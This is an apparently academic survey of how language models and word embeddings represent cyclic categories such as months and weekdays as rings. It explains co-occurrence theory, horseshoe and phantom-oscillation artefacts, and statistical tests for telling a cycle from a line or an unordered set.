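Correlation between the looks doesn't change the expected number of accidental rings, because expected values add up whether or not the looks are independent, but it does make the accidental rings come in clumps. If all 32 layers had exactly the same geometry, the researcher would have only ten different planes to look at. If those planes were independent, the chance of finding an accidental calendar order would fall from 59% to about 3%, but any that turned up would appear at all 32 layers. A ring that persists through twenty neighbouring layers is therefore much weaker evidence than twenty independent rings would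 be.

The calendar order of the months is unlikely to be due to chance. In GPT-2-small, Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes for each of 1,000 clusters of features. Even if all 4,000 planes had shown months in random order, only about one such search in 5,000 would find a plane with the months in calendar order.

For weekdays, the best answer to this objection doesn't use planes. Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest round trip through the seven centroids, using distances in the full space. If the centroids were equally far apart, all 360 round trips would be the same length, and noise would determine which came out shortest. In all three models they studied, the shortest trip followed calendar order for every ring they fitted. In their time-of-day experiment, the order held at every layer from 2 to 28. The layers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but a search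 over planes cannot have produced this result. The test establishes only the order, since weekdays along a bent line with two ends could also pass it.

A ring plot can still exaggerate how circular the weekdays are. David and Fomin measured the effective dimension of weekday centroids, which is 2 for a flat, regular ring and 6 for a simplex, where all seven points are equally distant. They found 4.8 in Gemma-31B and 5.0 in Qwen-27B, a model from Alibaba. To illustrate, if the ring lay in the two leading components and the remaining variance were spread evenly, an effective dimension of 4.8 would put days on opposite sides of the ring only about 27% further apart than neighbours, compared with 125% on a flat ring. The calendar order would then be a real but modest departure from a simplex, and a plot of the ring's plane would leave out the remaining variance.

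With four members, the correct order alone is almost no evidence of a cycle, because only three cyclic orders are possible. If the four seasons had no order in the model, a single plot would still have a one-in-three chance of showing them in sequence, and ten independent plots would include at least one correct order 98% of the time. An informal blog post, *The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams*, reports that the compass points form a clean square at some layers of a 40-layer Qwen3 model and a trapezoid at others. If the model gave these four words no order, we would still expect the correct order at about 13 of the 40 layers. The model may well represent directions, but showing this from the geometry would require finding that north is further from south than from east or west in the full space, before anyone chooses a plane to plot.

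## Where does a real circular arrangement come from?

The calendar order of the months in a model's representations is unlikely to be due to chance, and Karkada and colleagues trace it to the training text. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July", and a simple regularity in such co-occurrence counts is enough to place all twelve months on a circle. They prove this for word embeddings and then compare the result with a language model.

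### From counts to vectors

Slide a window along a text. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together in the window, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ by itself. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

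An entry of 0 means that two words co-occur as often as chance predicts. The entry is 0.67 for words that co-occur twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.67 for words that co-occur half as often as chance predicts.

This is the matrix that the inner products between word embeddings roughly match, and the best match comes from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector $v$ holds one number per word, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, so that $Mv=\lambda v$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If we rank the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

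$$\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\;v_\mu(i).$$

An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 leading eigenvectors. If the embedding has enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the inner products between the month vectors equal the matrix entries for the corresponding pairs of months. The arrangement that PCA finds among the months then follows from the 12-by-12 table of those entries.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

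The theory's main assumption is that the entry for two months in this table depends only on the interval between them, a property physicists call translation symmetry. January and February would then co-occur as strongly as November and December, or as December and January.

Let $C(d)$ be the entry for two members $d$ steps apart in a cycle of $n$. Going $d$ steps forward leads to the same place as going $n-d$ steps back, so $C(d)=C(n-d)$. Now try a wave with $k$ full cycles per year, $v_j=\cos(2\pi kj/n)$, as an eigenvector. Row $i$ of the product $Mv$ is

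$$\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{n}
=\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{n}\sum_{d}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}-\sin\frac{2\pi ki}{n}\sum_{d}C(d)\sin\frac{2\pi kd}{n}.$$

In the last sum, the terms for $d$ and $n-d$ have equal $C$ and opposite sines, so they cancel. Only a multiple of the original wave remains, which makes it an eigenvector with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}.$$

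The same steps work for the sine wave and give the same eigenvalue, so cosine and sine waves come in equally strong pairs. The exceptions are the constant wave ($k=0$), which PCA removes with the mean, and, when $n$ is even, the wave that alternates between two values. Plotting the slowest cosine against the slowest sine puts member $j$ at an angle of $360j/n$ degrees, so the twelve months form a regular dodecagon in calendar order.

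We can calculate how much of the variance the circle accounts for using every second month from February to December, with made-up entries $C(0)=1$, $C(1)=0.6$, $C(2)=0.3$ and $C(3)=0.2$.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Directions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 | 7% |

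The slowest pair holds 73% of the variance, which is the first-harmonic share of the calendar order. If all six months co-occurred equally, they would form a regular simplex and this share would be 40%. Even perfectly cyclic counts needn't give a flat ring. In the full space, neighbouring months in the example are 0.89 apart and opposite months 1.26, or about 1.4 times as far, whereas opposite corners of a flat hexagon are twice as far apart as neighbours.

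The remaining variance includes a wave with two cycles per year. It rises and falls twice around the circle, bending it into a saddle that Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle. This would explain the up-and-down pattern that Modell and colleagues saw in the third component of Mistral's representations of the months.

Translation symmetry guarantees only that the eigenvectors are waves. The slowest pair comes first if co-occurrence decays smoothly with the interval. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay describes the co-occurrence of months in Wikipedia well, except for $C(0)$, which reflects how often a word appears near itself. They point out that changing $C(0)$ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change their order. But in the example, raising $C(0)$ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first-harmonic share from 73% to 58%, even though the cycle is the same.

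### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

For the main experiment, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. Two words counted as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, with closer pairs counting for more. They also took activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed similar rings in the embeddings and the activations, with similar patterns of inner products. This comparison relies mainly on plots, and they say their predictions usually get the absolute size of each component wrong but the relative sizes right. One reason is that the theory assumes no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

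"May" breaks the symmetry because it is also a verb. In the Wikipedia embeddings it was so far out of place that the team excluded it when computing the principal components. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place through all the layers when the prompt was just the name of the month. With the longer prompt, the distortion faded from layer to layer as the model incorporated the context. A word embedding can't adjust to context in this way because it has a single vector for all senses of a word.

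Storan, Tolias and Miolane measured the effect of the verb "may" in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. "May" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month. They kept only occurrences with a number before them, two digits after them, or another month next to them, which left 3,129. The average cosine between the predicted and actual month vectors then rose from 0.90 to 0.96. Across 500 shuffles of the month labels, the average was 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles were below 0.53.

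The 0.96 compares "actual" and predicted vectors that both come from the same table of counts, so it doesn't test a forecast against independent data. The team computed the actual vectors by factorising the table, and the predicted ones by first averaging all entries with the same interval. The score therefore measures how nearly the counts depend on the interval alone. They come close, since the averages explain 87% of the variation in the entries. If the counts were exactly cyclic, the two leading eigenvalues would be equal, but they are 2.17 and 1.59, which makes the ring about 17% longer in one direction than in the other.

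Neither team tested days of the week. The weekend sets two of the seven days apart, so translation symmetry is less plausible for days than for months. Similarly, the many Wikipedia articles about the world wars put kinks in an otherwise smooth curve for historical years.

### Deleting every pair of months

The circle does not come only from months appearing near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month-month entry in the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if months co-occurred no more than chance predicts, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the modified matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original entries.

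The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, while "beach" does the opposite. To see how such words can replace the missing entries, let $B$ be a table with a row for each month and a column for each helper word, and suppose for simplicity that the helpers don't co-occur with one another either. The matrix and the resulting inner products between months are then

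$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&B\\B^\top&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{inner products}=(BB^\top)^{1/2}.$$

Each entry of $BB^\top$ compares the helper words of two months. January and February both appear with "ski", so their vectors are similar even if the two names never appear together. If the helpers are spread evenly over the year, each entry of $BB^\top$ also depends only on the interval between the two months, and the eigenvectors are the same waves as before.

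This also explains why the deletion does so little damage. In the team's model, the time of year is a hidden variable that makes some words more likely and others less. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only $12\times12=144$ entries, so those entries hardly matter when there are enough seasonal words. The embedding's limited number of dimensions also helps, because an embedding large enough to reproduce the whole matrix would reproduce the zeros too.

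Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle in a small matrix of only those words and the months. With seventeen number words instead, "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. So extra words help only if they vary with the season.

The team chose seasonal words by scoring how well each word's affinity with the months followed a wave with one cycle per year, so the selection already used the calendar order. That makes it less surprising that these words can restore the calendar. A useful check would be to choose words in the same way for a scrambled calendar and see whether they restore the scrambled order. Two other results avoid this problem. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings used the whole vocabulary rather than selected words, and randomly drawn words also reduced the error as their number grew, though more slowly than seasonal words did.

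### A circle of chords

The derivation of the waves does not involve time, so anything with the same symmetry in its counts should form the same shapes. Storan and colleagues extend the proof from cycles to other symmetries, and their main test uses music. They extracted 24,374 chords from Johann Sebastian Bach's 371 chorales and studied the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western harmony. They counted two chords as co-occurring if they were at most three chords apart.

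Transposing a piece moves every note up or down by the same amount, and mirroring it turns major chords into minor ones and minor chords into major ones. If neither operation changes how often chords co-occur, the 24-by-24 co-occurrence table needs only 19 different values. These 19 values explained 82% of the variation in Bach's table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well.

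In the leading plane, the twelve major chords formed a ring, and the minor chords formed a second ring interleaved with the first. The predicted positions matched the actual ones with an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for relabelled chords. The chords follow the circle of fifths, so C sits between F and G. If we number the major chords by semitone, from C to B, the leading wave completes five cycles in twelve steps rather than one. Moving up a semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Moving up a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours on the ring.

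The symmetry allows all of these waves, and this one is the strongest because Bach often moves between chords a fifth apart. The symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine the order of a ring. Months would also form a different ring if the ones that texts usually mentioned together were five apart.

The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the team chose layer 3 for having the leading components that showed the symmetry most strongly, and estimated the prediction from ChordBERT's own activations instead of from chord counts. The result shows that a trained network can have this symmetry, but it doesn't show that chord counts predicted it.

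### Circles that depend on compression, and circles that need no counts

Even cyclic counts don't always produce a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce each record to 1,000 numbers. The months formed a circle in both the raw records and the network's learned weights. "Christmas" pointed in the same direction as "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas".

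When the team made the network larger, the month circle disappeared and the months moved to right angles to each other, again forming the simplex of a category without order, although the text was as cyclic as before. The first ten Roman numerals still lay in order at a size where the months had already lost their circle, so different categories can lose their structure at different sizes.

In a simpler experiment, a network represented twelve artificial features whose correlations were exactly cyclic. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the circle because the best flat projection onto a circle has a total squared length of 2, compared with 12 for twelve separate directions of length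 1. If a model has no circle, the reason may therefore be the number of dimensions it had rather than its training text.

Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that can't come from co-occurrence. They trained a network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and showed it each pair of numbers at most once, so that no number appeared with its neighbours more often than with any other. The network still formed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for computing the answer. Keeping only the directions that held these values lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing those directions lowered it to 3%.

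They suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches the co-occurrences in the data. This works best when there is no match, since something other than co-occurrence must then have produced the circle. A match is less informative for months in a language model, because the co-occurrences of months in text already form a circle, and a circle may also be useful to a model that answers calendar questions.

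### Which intervals count as equal?

Karkada and colleagues assume that similarity depends on the interval, and derive a shape. Modell and colleagues start from a shape and ask which intervals fit it. Suppose that for nearby values of a concept, such as two dates $d$ days apart, the cosine between their unit vectors is some smooth function $g(d^2)$. For small $d$, the squared distance between the two vectors is then

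$$2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Each small step along the curve is then proportional to the step in the concept, and so are longer paths, because they are made of small steps. If one pair of dates is twice as many days apart as another, it should also be twice as far apart along the curve, however much the curve bends.

In OpenAI's text embeddings of the dates of the year, the length of the path between two dates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them around the calendar. The team got fits this close only after reducing the embeddings to a few principal components. Colours fitted their colour wheel only weakly. The path estimates are also fragile. Paths run through neighbouring points, so one false link between distant parts of a curve creates a short cut, and the team sometimes had to remove such links by hand.

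For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2-small, the number of years between two dates was a poor fit for the distance between their representations, because recent years were more spread out. Measuring each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. Since the team tried this scale after the simpler one had failed, the result is better evidence that recent years are spread out than that their spacing follows this exact formula. It also does not fit well with the Wikipedia counts, where the number of years between two dates predicted their co-occurrence fairly well. GPT-2 learned from a different collection of web pages, which may explain the difference, but neither team counted the years in that collection.

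### Predicting the shape of a control

With this theory, researchers can estimate the geometry of any category, including a proposed control, before they look inside a model. They count how often its members co-occur, compute the normalised matrix, subtract the means of its rows and columns, and find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The theory predicts something close to a simplex if the eigenvalues are nearly equal, and a ring if one pair of waves dominates. The counts also determine the order of the members around the ring. A control for which the theory predicts a ring would be a poor test of whether rings appear without a cycle.

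However, the months' deleted entries are a reason not to rely on the small table alone. Even if a category's members rarely appear together in text, the words around them could still give them an order. It is safer to compute embeddings for a large vocabulary, with many fewer dimensions than words, and then pick out the members. Words with several senses, such as "clubs" and "spades", need the same care as "May".

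The measured co-occurrence pattern also depends on the choice of text. Other researchers had found that large language models arrange the names of stars and constellations by position in the sky. Storan and colleagues measured the correlation between these names' co-occurrence in text and their closeness in the sky. In text8, it was only 0.01, because most of the names usually meant something else. In four stargazing guides with 131,000 words in total, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The team chose these four from 24 astronomy books because they passed a significance test at the 5% level, which about one of the 24 would pass by chance. Still, anyone relying on text8 would have predicted no arrangement and considered the stars a good unordered control.

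For language models, such a prediction is an informed guess, since the proofs cover only word embeddings. Activations also reflect how a model splits text into tokens. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so the activations for 1735 and 1835 were similar for reasons unrelated to history. Among the US states, the strongest component separated two-token names from the rest. Co-occurrence counts for whole words can't predict either effect. Karkada and colleagues made their deletions only in the matrix behind the word embeddings. A stronger test would be to change how months co-occur in a language model's training text, retrain the model, and see whether the ring changes as predicted.

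## Which measurements tell a cycle from an unordered set and from a line?

The centroids of the weekdays could form a ring, a strip with two ends or a simplex, and all three can look alike in a two-dimensional plot. A researcher can distinguish them by the distances between centroids in the full space, but only after fixing the order of the days before looking at the model. No single measurement is enough, because some give nearly the same value for a ring and a strip, and one gives the same value for a ring and a simplex.

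### The first-harmonic share

Let $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$ be the centroids in the stated order, with their mean subtracted. Take the cosine and sine directions $u$ and $v$ that turned a simplex into a polygon, and use their entries as weights:

$$p=\sum_k u_k x_k,\qquad q=\sum_k v_k x_k,\qquad F=\frac{|p|^2+|q|^2}{\sum_k|x_k|^2}.$$

The first-harmonic share $F$ is the fraction of the variance among the centroids that follows one wave around the stated cycle. For a regular polygon in the stated order, every centroid is a combination of one cosine and one sine, so $F=1$. For a regular simplex, $F=2/(n-1)$ in every order.

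The value $2/(n-1)$ is also the average over all orders for any other arrangement, however irregular. To see why, expand the numerator:

$$|p|^2+|q|^2=\frac2n\sum_{i,j}x_i\cdot x_j\,\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n}.$$

Write $T$ for the total $\sum_k|x_k|^2$. The terms with $i=j$ add up to $T$ in every order. In a random order, two different members are equally likely to be 1, 2, … or $n-1$ steps apart. The cosines of those steps add up to $-1$, so their average is $-1/(n-1)$. The inner products between different members add up to $-T$, because the centred vectors sum to zero. The average numerator is therefore

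$$\frac2n\left(T+\frac{T}{n-1}\right)=\frac{2T}{n-1}.$$

For seven members, such as the days of the week, the calendar order, the order that jumps two days at a time (Monday, Wednesday, Friday and so on) and the order that jumps three days at a time use three different pairs of directions. Together these pairs hold all the variance, so their shares add up to 100%. The same is true of any other order and the versions of it that jump two and three places at a time, so the average share across all orders is a third.

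A share well above 33% for weekdays, or 18% for months, is evidence against a simplex but much weaker evidence for a cycle. Suppose a model represented only how warm each month is, as a smooth yearly wave. The months would lie on a line from January to July, with spring months on top of autumn months, and $F$ would still be 1. In this case $p$ and $q$ point along the same line, which makes it easy to detect. In general they define an ellipse, so researchers should report the ratio of its axes along with the share.

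Members that are evenly spaced along a straight line in their proper order also score high. Their share is

$$F=\frac{6}{(n^2-1)\sin^2(\pi/n)},$$

which is 66% for seven members and 63% for twelve. A more realistic comparison uses two made-up arrangements of seven unit vectors. In both, the inner product between two members $d$ steps apart is $e^{-d/3}$. In the ring, $d$ is the number of steps the shorter way round. In the strip, there is no way round, so the first and last members are six steps apart. The ring's share is 71% and the strip's is 63%. With real centroids, which are never this regular, a difference of eight points would settle nothing.

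### The shortest closed tour

The tour test, which Gupta and colleagues applied to the weekdays, checks whether the shortest round trip through the centroids follows the stated order. If a category has no order, every round trip is equally likely to be the shortest, so the test's false-positive rate is exactly 1 in 360 for seven members. The rate is 1 in 60 for six members and 1 in 12 for five, so a category needs at least six members for a result to reach the usual 5% significance level.

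A strip can pass the test too. Every round trip through its seven members has to go from one end to the other and back, so the steps cover at least 12 positions in total. In the made-up strip, distance grows more and more slowly with the number of positions. The shortest round trip therefore takes six single steps and one long jump back to the start, which is the stated order. On a perfectly straight line, the jump is as long as the six single steps combined, and the stated order ties with 15 other round trips.

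### Leaving one member out

A linear probe can place the seven days at their calendar angles, or in any other order, even if their representations form a simplex. A better test is to fit the probe on six days, excluding every prompt that contains the seventh, and then check where it places the seventh.

On a regular simplex the answer is always the same, and always wrong. Give each member its own axis, and let $t_k=(\cos\theta_k,\sin\theta_k)$ be its target on the circle. The probe has an intercept $b$ and adds a vector $w_k$ for axis $k$, so fitting the six days exactly requires $w_k=t_k-b$. Many probes do this, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm probe, the one with the smallest weights. Nothing in the training data involves the missing day's axis, so its weight $w_0$ is zero. The other weights are smallest when $b$ is the mean of the six targets. Since all seven targets add up to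 zero, that mean is

$$b=-\frac{t_0}{6}.$$

For the missing day, the probe predicts $w_0+b=-t_0/6$. This point is in the direction opposite the day's true position, one sixth of the way from the centre to the circle.

A simplex gives an angular error of 180 degrees for every day, whereas random guessing would average 90. So a hidden anti-order isn't needed to explain why an unordered category scores far below chance. An error of 90 degrees also doesn't show that there is no order to find, because a simplex would give a larger error.

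The prediction can land at the correct angle even when the days form something close to a simplex, with only a slight cyclic tendency. For a regular ring in two directions, with the remaining variance spread evenly over the other four, the missing day lands at the correct angle as soon as each ring direction holds 25% more variance than each of the others. That is a first-harmonic share of only 38%. In practice, the margin will have to be larger because the centroids are noisy.

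The test can also help distinguish a strip from a ring if the researcher looks at each member's error separately. In the made-up ring, all seven errors are zero. In the made-up strip, the five inner members land within 2 degrees of their targets because each has a neighbour on both sides. The first and last members have only one neighbour each, and they miss by 48 degrees, nearly the full 51-degree step between adjacent positions on the circle. The average error for the strip is 15 degrees, which could be mistaken for evidence of a circle.

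### Why an open order bends

A strip can look like most of a ring because ordered data rarely stay straight in a plot. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, explained this using votes in the United States House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls in 2005 and defined the distance $d$ between two members as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They then replaced $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which is nearly the same for similar members but levels off for dissimilar ones. When they plotted the members using multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA that turns a table of distances into points, each party formed a horseshoe.

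Nothing about the politics was circular. In the theoretical model, politicians are evenly spaced along an interval from 0 to 1, and $x$ is a politician's place on it. The two leading components are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The first component rises along almost the whole interval, while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Scaling would have returned a straight line if the distances had been exact. The arch appears because the distances level off, which makes the two ends seem closer together than they are.

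Diaconis and colleagues give a more general reason for the horseshoe. Their table of distances belongs to a class of matrices called totally positive. By standard theory, the first component of such a matrix rises steadily and the second rises and falls, so plotting the two against each other produces a horseshoe. Psychologists have long called this the Guttman effect, and ecologists have met it so often that they have methods for removing it. The paper cites a survey of Belgium in which a horseshoe of ecological measurements mostly followed altitude.

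The horseshoe recovers the order of the politicians along the curve, but that order need not reflect the property the researcher has in mind. The curve arranged politicians by how often they voted together, which mostly but not always matched ideology. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 votes selected by a campaign group, but never on the same vote, and the method ranked them 248th and 373rd.

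Representations of historical years should bend in the same way. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open curve if two years co-occur less the further apart they are, with no wraparound from 1999 to 1900. Modell and colleagues found a curve like this in GPT-2-small.

### Phantom oscillations

The components after the second are also waves. Maxwell Shinn named these waves phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper about brain recordings. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that PCA finds oscillating components in any data that change smoothly over time or space, or that contain shifted copies of one signal, even if nothing in the data oscillates. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) list the typical signs: each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies account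 for more of the variance.

Plotting a network's training with PCA can create the same problem, since even a purely random walk would trace smooth, looping Lissajous curves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which plots the training of small transformers this way, therefore treats a turning point as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar data changed along with it.

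Frequencies can help distinguish a ring from a strip. On a ring, the components are waves that make whole numbers of cycles and come in equally strong pairs. On a strip, they come singly, and each makes about half a cycle more than the one before. In the made-up ring, the four leading components account for 36%, 36%, 8% and 8% of the variance. In the made-up strip, the first three account for 46%, 22% and 12%. A first component that rises from one end of the order to the other and has twice the variance of the second points towards a strip. A smaller ratio is less clear evidence, because a real ring can be an ellipse.

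Skipping the first component removes the best clue that the members lie along a line. The second and third components of a strip complete about one and one and a half cycles, respectively, and plotting them against each other gives a loop around the centre that crosses itself near its ends. In the made-up strip, seven members plotted this way appear around the centre in the correct order, except that the first and last have swapped places. A reader could easily mistake this plot for a slightly untidy ring.

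Engels and colleagues usually left out the first component, which they took to measure intensity. This is harmless if the component encodes only intensity, but if it also encodes part of the order, leaving it out can make an open curve look closed. A researcher can check by looking at how the members are ordered along the omitted component.

Kitouni and colleagues faced this problem with networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The vectors for the numbers of protons and neutrons formed a helix, but a smooth open order could produce something similar. They gave two reasons to think the components were meaningful. First, a few components were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. This shows that those components hold useful information, but a phantom oscillation would also pass this test, because its components still encode each number's place in the order. Second,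 the components had features that smoothness doesn't produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers. This is better evidence, because smooth data put very little variance into a pattern that alternates at every step.

### The closure ratio

The most direct way to test whether an order closes is to measure the gap:

$$R=\frac{|x_{n-1}-x_0|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}|x_{k+1}-x_k|}.$$

The closure ratio $R$ divides the distance between the two ends by the mean distance between neighbours. For a regular polygon it is 1. In the made-up strip, the squared distance between two members $d$ steps apart is $2-2e^{-d/3}$, so

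$$R=\sqrt{\frac{1-e^{-6/3}}{1-e^{-1/3}}}\approx1.75.$$

A ratio well above 1 is evidence of an open order, but there is no universal threshold. For 100 years with inner products $e^{-d/30}$, the ratio would be 5.4, mainly because neighbouring years are close together. The ratio also depends on the space in which we measure it. For the seven-member strip, it falls from 1.75 to 1.3 if we use only the plane of the second and third components.

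A ratio near 1 is harder to interpret, because a simplex also has a ratio of 1. It is evidence of a cycle only if neighbours are closer to each other than non-neighbours. The following table gives all the measurements for five arrangements of seven members. The fifth column is the mean distance between non-neighbours divided by the mean distance between neighbours, excluding the pair of ends. The last column is the angular error for a member left out of the probe's training data.

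| Arrangement | First-harmonic share | Is the stated order the shortest tour? | Closure ratio | Non-neighbours / neighbours | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heptagon | 100% | Yes | 1 | 2.0 | 0° |
| Made-up ring | 71% | Yes | 1 | 1.4 | 0° |
| Made-up strip | 63% | Yes | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0–2° inside, 48° at the ends |
| Straight line | 66% | Tied with 15 others | 6 | 3.1 | 25–180° |
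| Regular simplex | 33% | Tied with all others | 1 | 1 | 180° |

Noise makes a strip look more closed than it is. Each centroid is an average over a limited number of prompts, and its random error adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which brings the distances closer to equal. For example, adding 1 to every squared distance in the made-up strip lowers its closure ratio from 1.75 to 1.32.

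To avoid this, the researcher can split the prompts into two independent halves and compute centroids $a_k$ from one and $b_k$ from the other. The product

$$(a_i-a_j)\cdot(b_i-b_j)$$

estimates the squared distance between members $i$ and $j$ without this inflation, because errors in the two halves are unrelated and cancel on average. The halves should use different sentence templates, or the errors won't be independent.

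Researchers also need to fix the ends in advance. Some calendars start the week on Monday and others on Sunday, and a researcher who cuts the circle at its widest gap will always find a ratio above 1 unless the spacing is perfectly even. Even if the weekend has no effect on the spacing, the gap between Sunday and Monday has a one-in-seven chance of being the widest.

*The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams* reports this gap. In a Qwen3 model, the days of the week ran around the centre in order, but at several layers Sunday and Monday were further apart than any other consecutive days. The distance from the centre grew from Monday to Sunday, so the shape was closer to a spiral than to a circle. For the months, the gap between December and January was smaller relative to the others. The post plausibly suggests that this is because people often write about the week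 as running from Monday to the weekend and then starting again.

This work is informal, was done with a good deal of AI assistance, and measures the shapes in a plane chosen by PCA, so it shows at most that the question deserves a proper test. The author fitted a rotation that takes each day to the next, and its angle was near 51 degrees, the value for a perfect seven-day cycle. This matters for designing a proper test because an angle near that value can hide a gap that shows up in distances.

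### Searching for rings automatically

Engels and colleagues wanted a method that would find multi-dimensional features without starting from a chosen concept such as the weekdays. If a model represents a concept as a ring, a sparse autoencoder will probably cover the ring with many similar directions, each active on a different part. They therefore grouped the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined each reconstruction with PCA.

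Two scores then ranked the groups. Both measure whether a set of points can be broken down into something simpler. The separability index is

$$S=\min I(a;b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates of the points after a rotation, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The minimum is over all rotations. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, $S$ is zero, and the feature is better described as two separate ones. The mixture index is the largest fraction of the points $f$ that fit into a thin band:

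$$M_\epsilon=\max_{v,c}\;P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right),$$

with $\epsilon=0.1$. A high value suggests that one direction is inactive most of the time, as when several unrelated features take turns. A promising group has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$, so the team ranked groups by $(1-M_\epsilon)S$.

By these definitions, a category such as dog breeds, with one axis per breed, is a mixture and should score badly. With seven equally common breeds, six have the value zero on the poodle axis, so the mixture index is at least 86%. The index therefore seems to guard against mistaking an unordered category for a ring.

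The protection is weaker in practice, because the team computed the indices on planes of two principal components and averaged them. Both indices depend only on where the points fall in the plane, so if a plane happens to show a simplex as a heptagon, the simplex scores the same in that plane as a real ring. Averaging over several planes makes such accidents less likely to affect the result, but doesn't rule that out.

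Neither index uses the order of the members, so a ring of weekdays in scrambled order would score as well as one in calendar order. The indices also don't test whether the order wraps around. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2-small, the weekdays ranked 9th, the twentieth-century years 15th and the months 28th, so the years ranked above the months even though they don't form a cycle. When the scores were combined differently, the years ranked 12th and the months 105th. A high rank is therefore not evidence of a cycle, though the method is good at finding candidates to examine and found the weekdays without any labels.

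### Comparing several shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, begin at the other end, with a list of shapes. Each shape is a formula for the distance between two labels. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December and $\delta$ is the difference between two of them, two of the formulas are

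$$\text{circle: }2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta)\big),\qquad\text{semicircle: }2\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\delta\big).$$

The two ends of the year are at distance 0 on the circle and at distance 2, the maximum, on the semicircle. The other shapes are a straight line, logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, a second kind of circle for discrete steps, and unordered clusters in which all distances are equal.

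For each shape, the method looks for a linear map $W$ into three dimensions that makes the distances between activations match the formula. It then measures the mismatch on activations that it has not used for fitting:

$$\text{stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(|Wx_i-Wx_j|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

The best-fitting shape is the one with the lowest stress. This comparison improves on showing only that a circle fits, because it also tests whether a semicircle or a line fits better.

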